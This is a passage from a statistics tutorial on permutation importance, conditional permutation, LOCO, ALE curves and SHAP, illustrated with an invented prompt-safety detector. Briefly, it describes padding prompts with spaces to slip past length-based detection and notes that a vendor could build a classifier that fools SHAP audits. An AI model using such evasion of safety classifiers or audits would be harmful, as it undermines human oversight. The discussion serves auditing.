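Dilution usually outweighs inflation when a feature with many near-copies is compared with a feature that has none. A detector with ten measures of prompt length could rely mainly on length while all ten rank at the bottom. Inflation is more likely when the model is flexible, the data is limited, and the correlated features either have separate effects or include an irrelevant one next to a useful one. In simulated data with two correlated features, *TRIP* (2025), which introduces a test for such cases, found permutation scores far above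 the scores obtained with replacement values that were plausible given the other features.

Both effects can occur in one model. In the small forest, the importance of token count was too high and that of character count too low. Shuffling the two columns together keeps each character count with its real token count. This gives the pair an importance of 0.0018, which is four times the score of either feature and exactly what the true rule gives. The shuffled pair may still form unrealistic combinations with a third feature, such as perplexity, so the group should include every feature strongly correlated with the pair.

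The effect of extrapolation is rarely this easy to isolate in real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature was among the more important features by out-of-bag permutation importance, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data before measuring the loss. Extrapolation could explain part of the difference. But retraining also lets other features, such as the season, substitute for temperature, so the second score would be lower even if the first were free of error.

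### Is the score wrong if the model really behaves that way?

One reply is that the forest in the table does give a prompt with many characters and few tokens a score of 5%, so shuffling measured its behaviour correctly. Shuffling got the relationship between length and harm wrong, but an auditor may not have asked about that. Hooker and colleagues accept this distinction. They treat a feature's importance as an estimate of the importance it would have under the true relationship, and contrast this with a "model audit", which takes the trained model as fixed and only summarises what it does.

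When a feature's value is unknown, a method can fill it in independently of the other features, as shuffling does, or with values consistent with theirs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They discuss Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features, but the same choice applies to permutation importance and partial dependence.

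One test used a linear model trained on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Filling in values independently gave body mass index no credit, which is correct for this model. The other approach gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, such as waist circumference.

Two further experiments favoured different sides:

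- **Loans.** A model predicted whether borrowers would default. Chen and colleagues ranked the features for each applicant and set them to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model.
- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, served as the predictor. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes.

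The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because setting one feature to its average while leaving the rest alone breaks the correlations just as the winning method does. Real applicants who raise their income would probably change other features too. In the gene experiment, a simpler solution was to use a model that shares its weight among correlated genes. With the independent method, this model recovered similar numbers of true genes, and it trained in seconds, while the alternative took six hours of computation.

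Researchers still disagree about the independent approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as recommending it for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, because the independent approach tests a model where no data exists. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also argues against the independent approach and reports that restricted shuffles are much better at identifying the features that generated the data. This result is about the data and leaves open which shuffle better describes a fixed model. The two approaches agree when the features are independent.

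Shuffling a feature is still informative when the question is whether a deployed safety classifier uses that feature at all. If an auditor shuffles the source ID column and any of a detector's scores change, that proves the detector uses the column. Unchanged scores don't prove that the detector ignores the source, because other features may still reveal it, as they did in Fomin's data.

It also holds for some questions about attacks. Some tokenisers merge long runs of spaces into single tokens, so an attacker could pad a request with spaces to produce a prompt with many characters and few tokens. The training data may contain no such prompt, but the detector's score for it still matters. Here the auditor should look at the predictions for prompts that someone could write, because shuffling mixes these with impossible ones.

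The reply fails when the auditor wants to know what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, or how much the detector's accuracy on ordinary traffic depends on a feature. It is also less convincing for permutation importance than for partial dependence. A PDP needs no labels, but permutation importance compares each prediction with a label, and a shuffled prompt keeps the label of the original. Nobody has judged whether a prompt with 6,000 characters and 12 tokens is harmful, so the rise in loss is not an error rate on any set of prompts the detector could receive.

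## Which alternatives handle correlated features, and what does each one measure?

Shuffling one of two correlated columns produces unrealistic rows because the other column stays the same. An analyst can avoid this by choosing replacement values that fit each case's other features, by retraining the classifier without the feature, or by treating the correlated features as a group. These procedures measure different things, and their scores for the same data can differ by a factor of 40.

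Suppose an outcome equals $x_1+x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A model has learned this rule exactly, and the loss is squared error.

| Procedure | Importance | Extra model needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle $x_1$ | 2 | None | The trained model's use of $x_1$, including on unrealistic cases |
| Shuffle $x_1$ conditionally on $x_2$ | 0.38 | A model of $x_1$ given $x_2$ | The trained model's use of what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$ |
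| Remove $x_1$ and retrain (LOCO) | 0.19 | A retrained classifier | What any model loses without $x_1$ |
| Shuffle $x_1$ and retrain | 0.19 | A retrained classifier | What any model loses without $x_1$ |
| Shuffle both together | 7.6 | None | The trained model's use of the pair |
| Remove both and retrain | 3.8 | A retrained classifier | What any model loses without the pair |

None of these numbers is wrong. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, makes the same point about ordinary permutation importance, which can give a high score to a feature that only stands in for another. The letter calls this "not outright wrong" because there are several concepts of importance. But people used to regression coefficients may not expect such a score.

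### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's values with ones that are plausible given the other features. In the invented detector, an auditor could group prompts with similar character counts and shuffle token count only within each group. A 6,000-character prompt with 1,500 tokens might then be assigned 1,430 tokens, but not 12.

In the two-feature example, the best prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.9x_2$, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A conditional shuffle changes only this unpredictable part of $x_1$, so the importance is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Hooker and Mentch give the general formula for a linear model:

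$$I_j^{\text{cond}}=2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j\mid x_C)$$

where $x_C$ stands for the other features. The only difference from ordinary permutation importance is that the variance left after predicting $x_j$ from the other features replaces its full variance.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, introduced a version for forests. They explain its purpose with a study of hospitals, in which the rate of complications after surgery was correlated with mortality. The correlation disappeared when the comparison covered only patients who were similarly ill, because hospitals with many severe cases have more complications and more deaths. Ordinary shuffling breaks the link between complications and severity as well as any link between complications and mortality, so it can make complications look important. Conditional permutation is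 meant to break only the second link. It works as follows for each tree:

1. Compute the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag cases.
2. Choose the features to hold fixed, and collect every cut-off that the tree uses on them.
3. Extend these cut-offs across the whole table to form a grid of cells. Two cut-offs on character count and one on the ethics rating give six cells.
4. Shuffle the feature under study within each cell and compute the accuracy again.

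A feature's importance is the fall in accuracy, averaged over all trees. In their simulation, Strobl and colleagues held fixed every feature whose correlation with the studied feature was at least 0.2. For tables that mix numbers and categories, they suggest using the p-value of an association test instead to choose which features to hold fixed. They argue that holding too many features fixed does no harm in theory, but holding too few brings back the original distortion.

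The simulation used the same 12 features as the Nicodemus and colleagues study described earlier, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Ordinary permutation importance greatly overestimated the importance of these four. With conditional permutation, the two correlated features with coefficients of 5 scored about the same as the two uncorrelated features with coefficients of −5. The correlated features with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored somewhat too high.

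Strobl and colleagues count the near-equality as a success because it matches the coefficients. But an exact conditional shuffle would not produce it, according to the formula above. The other three correlated features leave only 13% of each one's variance unexplained, so a correlated feature should get only 13% of the importance of an uncorrelated one with a coefficient of the same size. The grid apparently removed only part of the correlation. Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the test with larger trees and found that the uncorrelated features scored higher than the correlated ones when each split could choose among three or eight features. They note that this pattern doesn't match the coefficients either, and that the scores of the uncorrelated features varied a great deal.

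*Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) lets the user set the threshold for holding features fixed. With a lenient threshold, many features are held fixed, and the score measures only what a feature adds to the rest. If the threshold is so strict that no feature passes, the score is ordinary permutation importance. Two reports of "conditional importance" for the same forest can therefore differ because they used different thresholds, so readers need to know the threshold.

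### Conditional values for any classifier

Forests already provide a grid, but other models need a separate way to generate plausible values. One method predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, and adds them back to the predictions. This can still create impossible values. For example, a 40-character prompt with a predicted count of about 10 tokens would end up with −190 tokens if it received an error of −200 from a much longer prompt.

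*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* solves this by first converting each feature to a normal distribution based on the ranks of its values. The method then shuffles the errors on that scale and converts the results back, so no value can fall outside the observed range. The new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

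Restricting the shuffle to plausible values can greatly reduce a feature's measured importance. In a linear regression with interactions for Boston house prices, an unrestricted shuffle of a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is 84. The restricted shuffle raised it by 0.72. But a second method of generating plausible values still raised it by 54, so the result depends heavily on how well the generator works. The choice of method made much less difference for a random forest trained on the same data.

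That second method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it is generated without the labels, so it adds no information about them. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) uses knockoffs in a statistical test called conditional predictive impact. The test compares a model's loss with the real feature to its loss with the knockoff, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It works with any type of model and any loss, and can cover several features at once. Conditional predictive impact and conditional permutation importance are both abbreviated CPI.

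All these methods work without changing the classifier, so an outside auditor can use them on a deployed product. The auditor still needs enough data to model how the features depend on each other.

### Removing a feature and retraining

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) compares the classifier with one that never had access to the feature ("covariate" is a statistician's word for feature). Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe the procedure:

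1. Split the labelled cases into two halves.
2. Train the model on the first half.
3. Delete the feature and train the same kind of model again on the same half.
4. For each case in the second half, subtract the loss of the full model from the loss of the reduced one.
5. Average these differences.

As a formula, with $m$ cases in the second half and $f_{-j}$ for the model trained without feature $j$,

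$$\text{LOCO}_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[L(y_i,f_{-j}(x_{i,C}))-L(y_i,f(x_i))\right]$$

A positive score means that the feature helped. In the two-feature example, the model without $x_1$ predicts $1.9x_2$, because it uses $0.9x_2$ to estimate the missing $x_1$. Its errors have a variance of 0.19, which is the LOCO score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes LOCO as a general version of $R^2$, up to scaling. The outcome has a variance of 3.8, so the model still has an $R^2$ of 0.95 without $x_1$, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same coefficient in the full model.

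The conditional score is twice the LOCO score for the same reason that shuffling a feature raised the error more than replacing it with its mean. A conditional shuffle discards the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ can't predict and adds a random substitute, while LOCO only discards it. The factor of 2 holds for any perfect model under squared error, as long as LOCO's retrained model is also the best possible.

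Because LOCO produces one difference per case, standard statistical methods give a confidence interval for the average difference. Lei and colleagues also suggest using the median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme errors. They tested this on 200 simulated cases with 500 features, of which five mattered. A linear method that selects features kept 17, including all five. The LOCO intervals for those five were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were all close to zero. These intervals don't cover the variation that would come from training the two models on different data.

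LOCO requires one extra training run per feature, which takes little compute for the invented detector's five features but a lot for a classifier with thousands. It also requires the training data and procedure, which outside auditors often lack.

Retraining also changes what the score measures. Suppose the deployed detector measures length only by character count. Shuffling that column would make its predictions much worse. But a new detector retrained without character count would use token count instead and perform almost as well, so LOCO would be near zero. That score means the developers could drop the column and retrain with little loss in performance, not that the deployed detector ignores length.

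### Shuffling a feature and retraining

Permute-and-relearn keeps the column but shuffles it before training a new model. The original and new models both make predictions for the real rows, so neither has to extrapolate to impossible ones. Hooker and Mentch prefer this to deletion for statistical comparisons because both models have the same number of features. In a forest, for example, deleting a column changes which features are available at each split.

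In the linear example, the shuffled column has no relation to the outcome, so the new model gives it a coefficient of zero and makes the same predictions as a model without it. The score is therefore 0.19, the same as for LOCO. Hooker and Mentch state in their theorem that this score is twice the LOCO score, but their proof implies that the two are equal. They also consider retraining on conditionally shuffled values, which again gives 0.19.

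### Why exact duplicates each score zero

If the detector's software exported the same length column under two names, the correlation between the two features would be 1. With a coefficient of 1 for each, the outcome is $2x_1$. Removing either column leaves the loss unchanged, because the retrained model doubles the coefficient of the other, so both LOCO scores are zero. Removing both columns raises the loss by 4, the entire variance of the outcome.

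When both coefficients are 1 and the correlation is $c$, each feature has a LOCO score of $1-c^2$ and the pair has a score of $2+2c$. As the correlation approaches 1, the individual scores fall to 0 while the pair's score rises to 4. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes the same criticism, that LOCO measures each feature's separate contribution and misses the value of the group.

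Conditional permutation has the same limitation. If two columns are identical, each one determines the other, so a conditional shuffle changes nothing and both get zero importance, even if the model relies on them.

A developer who deletes every feature with a LOCO score of zero would therefore remove both length columns and damage the detector. Deleting one feature at a time avoids this, because the second column's score rises from 0 to 4 once the first is deleted.

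### Treating correlated features as a group

Grouping correlated features and shuffling them together solves the problem more directly. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the sum $x_1+x_2$ has a variance of 3.8, so shuffling the pair together gives an importance of 2 × 3.8 = 7.6. Shuffling the features separately gives 2 for each, for a total of 4.

Analysts can also remove the group and retrain, which gives 3.8. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that LOCO extends to several features without new conceptual difficulties. The practical obstacle is the number of possible groups. Testing every pair takes 10 training runs for five features and 499,500 for a thousand, so analysts usually form groups in advance from the correlations or from what the features mean. For the invented detector, character count and token count would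 form one "length" group.

A group score doesn't show how to divide the importance among the group's members. It can also be low because features outside the group carry the same information, as happened with the 14 features that Fomin removed.

### How the measures compare in practice

Hooker and Mentch computed conditional permutation, LOCO and both kinds of relearning in their ten-feature simulation, using 10 datasets of 200 cases. Apart from random variation, the four measures ranked the features in the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, all four lowered the importance of the pair, whereas ordinary permutation raised it for forests and neural networks.

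Despite this agreement, the rankings don't follow the coefficients. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* gives the true conditional importance of $x_1$ in this simulation as 0.167 without correlation and 0.033 with it. With correlation, $x_1$ ranks below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. Hooker and Mentch note that dividing by the conditional variance could undo the reduction, but this is exact only for linear models. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features jointly and retrain.

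Conditional permutation was also easier in their simulation than it usually is, because they had generated the features themselves and could calculate the conditional distributions exactly.

Hooker and Mentch chose permute-and-relearn for the bicycle rental data because it needs no model of how the features depend on each other. Many features ranked similarly under this measure and ordinary out-of-bag importance, with temperature as the notable exception. They warn that someone who selects features by the ordinary measure might keep temperature and drop the year, which could harm later analysis. They did not compare the accuracy of forests trained on the features each measure would select, so the test shows that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't show which ranking is better.

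### Accumulated local effects, step by step

Partial dependence has the same problem with unrealistic rows, and retraining does not offer an obvious replacement for a curve. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which change each case's value only slightly:

1. Divide the feature's range into bins, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
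2. For every case in a bin, predict once with the feature at the bin's upper edge and once with it at the lower edge. Leave the other features alone.
3. Subtract the lower-edge prediction from the upper-edge one, and average these differences within the bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over all cases is zero.

With $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ as the edges of bin $k$, $n_k$ as its number of cases, and $k(v)$ as the bin that contains the value $v$, the curve is

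$$\text{ALE}_j(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in\text{bin }k}\left[f(z_k,x_{i,C})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,C})\right]-\text{constant}$$

The subtraction in step 3 separates the effects of correlated features. For example, if a model predicts $x_1+x_2^2$ and two predictions for the same case differ only in the value of $x_1$, subtracting one from the other cancels $x_2^2$ and leaves the change in $x_1$.

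Apley tested this model on 200 simulated points close to the line $x_2=x_1$. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, while the PDP for $x_1$ was much too high at low values, where it relied on feature combinations absent from the data. He then trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

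ALE is also faster, because it takes two predictions per case however many bins there are. The invented detector needs 20,000 predictions per feature for ALE and a million for a PDP with 100 points. On census data for 30,162 people, Apley's ALE curves took about 9 seconds each and the PDPs about 9 minutes. The plots looked nearly identical on this data, so correlated features don't always make a PDP wrong.

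### ALE and partial dependence for the two length features

Suppose a third of the prompts have 1,000 characters and 250 tokens, a third have 3,000 and 750, and a third have 5,000 and 1,250. On these prompts, the detector's score is 0.02 plus 0.01 per thousand characters, and token count has no effect. But the detector gives a score of 0.50 to prompts with over 4,000 characters and at most 500 tokens, which never occur in the data.

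| Curve | Short prompts | Medium prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP for token count | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ALE for token count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PDP for character count | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| ALE for character count | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

The PDP for token count makes prompts with few tokens look dangerous, because a third of its average at 250 tokens comes from impossible prompts that have 5,000 characters but only 250 tokens. With bins of 500 tokens, ALE varies the token count of the 5,000-character prompts only between 1,000 and 1,500, where their scores don't change. The ALE curve for character count rises by 0.04, as do the scores of the real prompts.

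ALE would not help with the small forest in the previous section, in which half the trees split on character count and half on token count. That forest's score is a sum of functions, one for each feature. Apley shows that ALE and PDPs both recover such functions correctly, so both curves for token count would rise by 3 percentage points. Both curves would describe the forest accurately. The error arose in training, when half the trees split on token count instead of character count.

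### Where ALE curves become unreliable

Narrower bins contain fewer cases, so their averages are noisier, and because the curve adds up these averages, an error in one bin shifts everything to its right. But wider bins move cases further from their real values, which brings back the extrapolation that ALE is supposed to avoid. Apley used 500 bins for the census data, about 60 people per bin.

Sparse regions are a particular problem for safety classifiers because attacks are rare. If gibberish attacks make up 3% of the prompts and each bin holds 5%, all of them fall into the top bin, which might range from a perplexity of 900 to 50,000. ALE would then replace a prompt's perplexity of 950 with 50,000, and the plot couldn't show that a threshold was at 1,000. In plots of two features, some cells contain no cases, and Apley marks these in black so that readers don't interpret them.

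Unordered categories have no neighbouring values, so they can't be changed by a small amount. To draw an ALE curve for the 500 source IDs, an analyst must first order them, for example by how similar their prompts are on the other features, and the curve depends on the order chosen.

Interactions also remain difficult. If a model predicts $x_1x_2$ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the PDP for $x_1$ is flat, while the ALE curve is the parabola $0.45(x_1^2-1)$. (Apley prints the factor as 0.9, but his definition gives half of that.) He considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and recommends looking at the two-feature plot. Opposite effects can cancel in an ALE curve, as they can in a PDP, and ALE has no individual curves to reveal them. Each bin uses different prompts, so the full curve does not show how the model's output would change if one short prompt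 grew very long.

Some papers, including *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), propose importance scores based on ALE. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* tested two such scores in the ten-feature simulation. One gave values and rankings far from the true conditional importance. The other gave equal scores to all five features with a coefficient of 1, regardless of the correlation within the pair. These scores match the coefficients but not the conditional importance.

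### Additive models fitted to the classifier's outputs

Another way to get curves without unrealistic rows is to approximate the classifier with a simpler model that people can read. An additive surrogate has one function for each feature and sums them:

$$f(x)\approx c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_p(x_p)$$

An auditor runs the classifier on real prompts and trains the surrogate to predict the resulting scores. The prompts don't need labels, so the auditor can use ordinary traffic. Each function $g_j$ can then be plotted as a curve, like a PDP. For boosted trees, log-odds are again usually the better scale.

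Hooker and Mentch recommend this approach because it uses the classifier's predictions only where there is data. They cite Tan and colleagues, who found that additive surrogates of neural networks represented the networks' overall behaviour better than combinations of local explanations did.

The surrogate's $R^2$ on fresh prompts measures how much of the variation in the classifier's scores the surrogate captures. For the detector that flags only prompts that are both long and high in perplexity, an additive surrogate can reach an $R^2$ of at most 2/3 when the two properties are independent and each occurs in half of the prompts. For the detector in which perplexity has opposite effects on long and short prompts, the $R^2$ would be zero, and the flat curves would be useless as an explanation. Adding functions of two features to the surrogate can capture such interactions, but it also adds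 plots to read.

A surrogate can have a high $R^2$ even if its individual curves are wrong. In the small forest, character count and token count separate real prompts into the same two groups, so a surrogate that attributes the whole rise of 6 percentage points to character count fits the forest's scores exactly as well as one that splits the rise equally between the two counts. The auditor can't tell from real traffic alone which curves match the forest. Giving the surrogate a single length feature avoids the arbitrary split. To separate the effects of the two counts, the auditor would have to write prompts that are long by one count but not the other, such as ones padded with spaces.

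## Do Shapley values avoid these biases?

Shapley values avoid one defect of permutation importance, whose scores do not add up to the model's performance. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a classifier, they divide a prediction among the features. Correlated features still cause trouble, because the calculation needs predictions for cases where some features are unknown, and there are several ways to produce them.

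### Dividing one prediction between two features

The detector from the earlier example gives a score of 1 to prompts that are both long and high in perplexity, and 0 to all others. Each property is present in half of the prompts, independently of the other, so the average score is 0.25. A prompt with both properties scores 1, which is 0.75 above the average, and Shapley values divide this difference between the two properties.

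We reveal the prompt's features one at a time and track the average score given what we know so far. If length comes first, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and perplexity then raises it to 1. Length earns 0.25 and perplexity 0.5. In the opposite order the amounts are reversed. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders, so each feature gets 0.375. As a formula,

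$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $p$ features, $S$ is a group of features that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when we know only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

A long prompt with low perplexity scores 0, which is 0.25 below the average. Its length contributes +0.125 and its perplexity −0.375. Length raises the score here because a long prompt is more likely to be flagged than a prompt we know nothing about.

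*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions that only this way of dividing the total satisfies. Two features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never contributes gets nothing. If we add two games together, each feature's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two games. This last condition is useful for random forests, because it makes a forest's explanation the average of its trees' explanations.

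### From Shapley values to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation. The third property is called consistency.

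In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average (value minus average). If a detector's score falls by 0.1 for each additional point of the ethics rating and the average rating is 4, the rating's SHAP value for a prompt rated 2 is +0.2.

Five features form only 32 groups, but each added feature doubles the number. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. They chose the weights so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

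Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction for cases that share the known values. This is hard to compute, so they approximate it by assuming the features are independent. SHAP's definition and its most general algorithm therefore give different values when features are correlated.

### Two identical features

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that receives two identical features but uses only the first. Suppose a detector's software exports the same column twice, with 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones, and the score equals the first copy. Half of the prompts are long. For a long prompt, the average predictions are as follows.

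| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First copy | 1 | 1 |
| Second copy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of first copy** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of second copy** | **0** | **0.25** |

The interventional version fills in unknown features with values from the whole dataset. If only the second copy is known, half the values drawn for the first copy are 0, so the method queries the detector about prompts that are short in one column and long in the other. The conditional version draws only values that fit the known ones, so it never creates such prompts. But it gives half the credit to a column the detector ignores.

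The impossible prompts cause no problems in this example, but they can in others. The detector in the earlier comparison of PDPs and ALE curves gives real prompts scores between 0.03 and 0.07 whatever their token count, but it gives 0.50 to impossible prompts with many characters and few tokens. For a short prompt with a score of 0.03, interventional SHAP gives token count +0.07 and character count −0.09. A reader would conclude that having few tokens made the prompt look dangerous. Conditional SHAP gives each feature −0.01.

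### The two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees without sampling groups of features. Its interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from real background cases, one case at a time, and averages the results. The path-dependent version needs no background cases. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases, as Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence does.

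Kumar and colleagues classify the path-dependent version as conditional because the shares in the branches reflect some of the correlation between features. But it gives zero to a feature the trees never use, because the trees hold no information about that feature. It would therefore give the same result as the interventional version on the table's example.

Another drawback of the path-dependent version is that its values can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose length and perplexity are correlated, so that 80% of long prompts have high perplexity but only 20% of short ones do. The detector still flags only long prompts with high perplexity, which make up 40% of all prompts. One tree can express this rule by splitting on length first, and another by splitting on perplexity first. Both trees make the same prediction for every prompt, but their path-dependent values differ. For a flagged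 prompt, the tree that starts with length gives 0.45 to length and 0.15 to perplexity, and the other tree gives the reverse. The interventional and fully conditional versions both give 0.3 to each feature.

An auditor who receives a chart of Shapley values therefore needs to know which version of SHAP produced it and, for the interventional version, which background cases it used.

### From single predictions to a ranking

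Analysts usually rank features for a whole dataset by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all cases. In the uncorrelated version of the length and perplexity detector, this average is 0.25 for both features.

The mean absolute SHAP value gives less weight to rare, strong effects than permutation importance does under squared error. Suppose two independent features have additive effects: high perplexity adds 0.5 to the scores of 3% of prompts, and a low ethics rating adds 0.1 to the scores of half of them. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.029 for perplexity and 0.05 for the rating, so the rating ranks first. If the model is correct, permutation importance is twice the variance of each effect, which is 0.0146 for perplexity and 0.005 for the rating, so perplexity ranks first. The choice of measure matters for a safety classifier if those 3% are the gibberish attacks.

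Mean absolute SHAP values are also computed without the labels, so they measure how much a feature moves the predictions, not whether it improves them. SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead divides the reduction in loss among the features. Without any features, the detector's best prediction is 0.25 for every prompt, with a mean squared error of 0.1875. Knowing one feature reduces the error to 0.125, and knowing both reduces it to zero. Each feature therefore has a SAGE value of about 0.094. The two SAGE values add up to the full 0.1875, whereas the two permutation importance scores add up to 0.5.

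### The bias towards features with many values

SHAP explains the predictions of the trained trees, including those that come from splits on noise, so it shares the bias of impurity importance. Loecher pointed this out and connected SHAP values for trees to the out-of-bag corrections for impurity importance.

In the earlier example, where the source ID was pure noise, a tree predicted a risk of 11.8% for one group of sources and 2.6% for the rest. The source ID's SHAP values are +6.8 percentage points for prompts from the first group and about −2.4 for the others, with a mean absolute value of 3.5.

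Using new prompts from the same sources does not lower this average, because the tree still gives them the same predictions and taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling. The correction has to use the labels, as MDI-oob does. Multiplying each prompt's SHAP value by its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and averaging gives 0.0016 on the training prompts and about zero on the new ones. SAGE with squared error also shows the noise, since the source ID's value is 0.0016 on the training prompts and −0.0016 on the new ones.

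### Should unknown features follow the known ones?

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish the real properties of a prompt from the numbers entered into the classifier. The entered numbers cause the output, however the real properties affect one another, and changing the entered token count doesn't change the entered character count. We should therefore measure an input's effect by setting its value and drawing the other inputs independently of that value. They warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, and note that the developers have since changed SHAP's software for trees accordingly.

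Kumar and colleagues reply that this version depends on how the model behaves where it has learned little. For example, if a model has the features $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product $X_3=X_1X_2$, almost any replacement for $X_3$ contradicts the other two. This weakness also allows deliberate deception. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair. A vendor could hide a safety classifier's reliance on a feature in the same way.

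The conditional version needs a model of how all the features depend on each other, and its results depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores of the others. In the uncorrelated detector, length and perplexity each get 0.375 for a flagged prompt. If the analyst adds a second copy of length, the detector's predictions for real prompts stay the same, but perplexity's score rises to 0.417 and the two copies of length get 0.167 each, or 0.333 in total.

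Some researchers use causal knowledge to decide how to divide credit among features. Frye and colleagues count only the orders of adding features in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that merely copies its cause gets no credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead lets a change in one feature also change the features it affects, and separates the direct effect from the indirect one. For a prompt detector, adding sentences would also change the token count. Such explanations vary with the causal assumptions, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

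This is the earlier dispute over whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data. The interventional version suits an auditor asking whether a deployed classifier uses a feature, but a score of zero does not prove that the feature is unused, because its contributions can cancel out.

### What a score of zero leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive SHAP value does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and that a value near zero does not imply that changing the feature would do nothing. People often draw both conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

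A detector with only one feature is enough to show the problem, because that feature's SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.1 to the 60% of prompts with perplexity below 1,000, 0.3 to the 20% between 1,000 and 6,000, and 0.9 to the remaining 20%. The average score is 0.3. A prompt with a perplexity of 5,900 also scores 0.3, so perplexity's SHAP value for that prompt is zero, even though a slight increase in perplexity would triple the score.

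The theorem covers any method whose scores add up to the prediction minus the average and which treats each feature separately when the model is additive. SHAP meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes between a baseline and the case. Bilodeau and colleagues make two main assumptions:

- **Some of the background data lies outside the range of changes under study.** If the question is what happens between perplexities of 5,000 and 7,000, the background must include prompts outside that range.
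- **The type of model is flexible enough.** It must be able to behave in any of the ways under comparison near the case, and to follow a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Under these assumptions, a feature's SHAP value can be any number, however the model behaves near the case. Someone who uses only that value to decide whether the score rises or falls with the feature cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess. If their rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose score rises, it is right at most 10% of the time for some models whose score falls.

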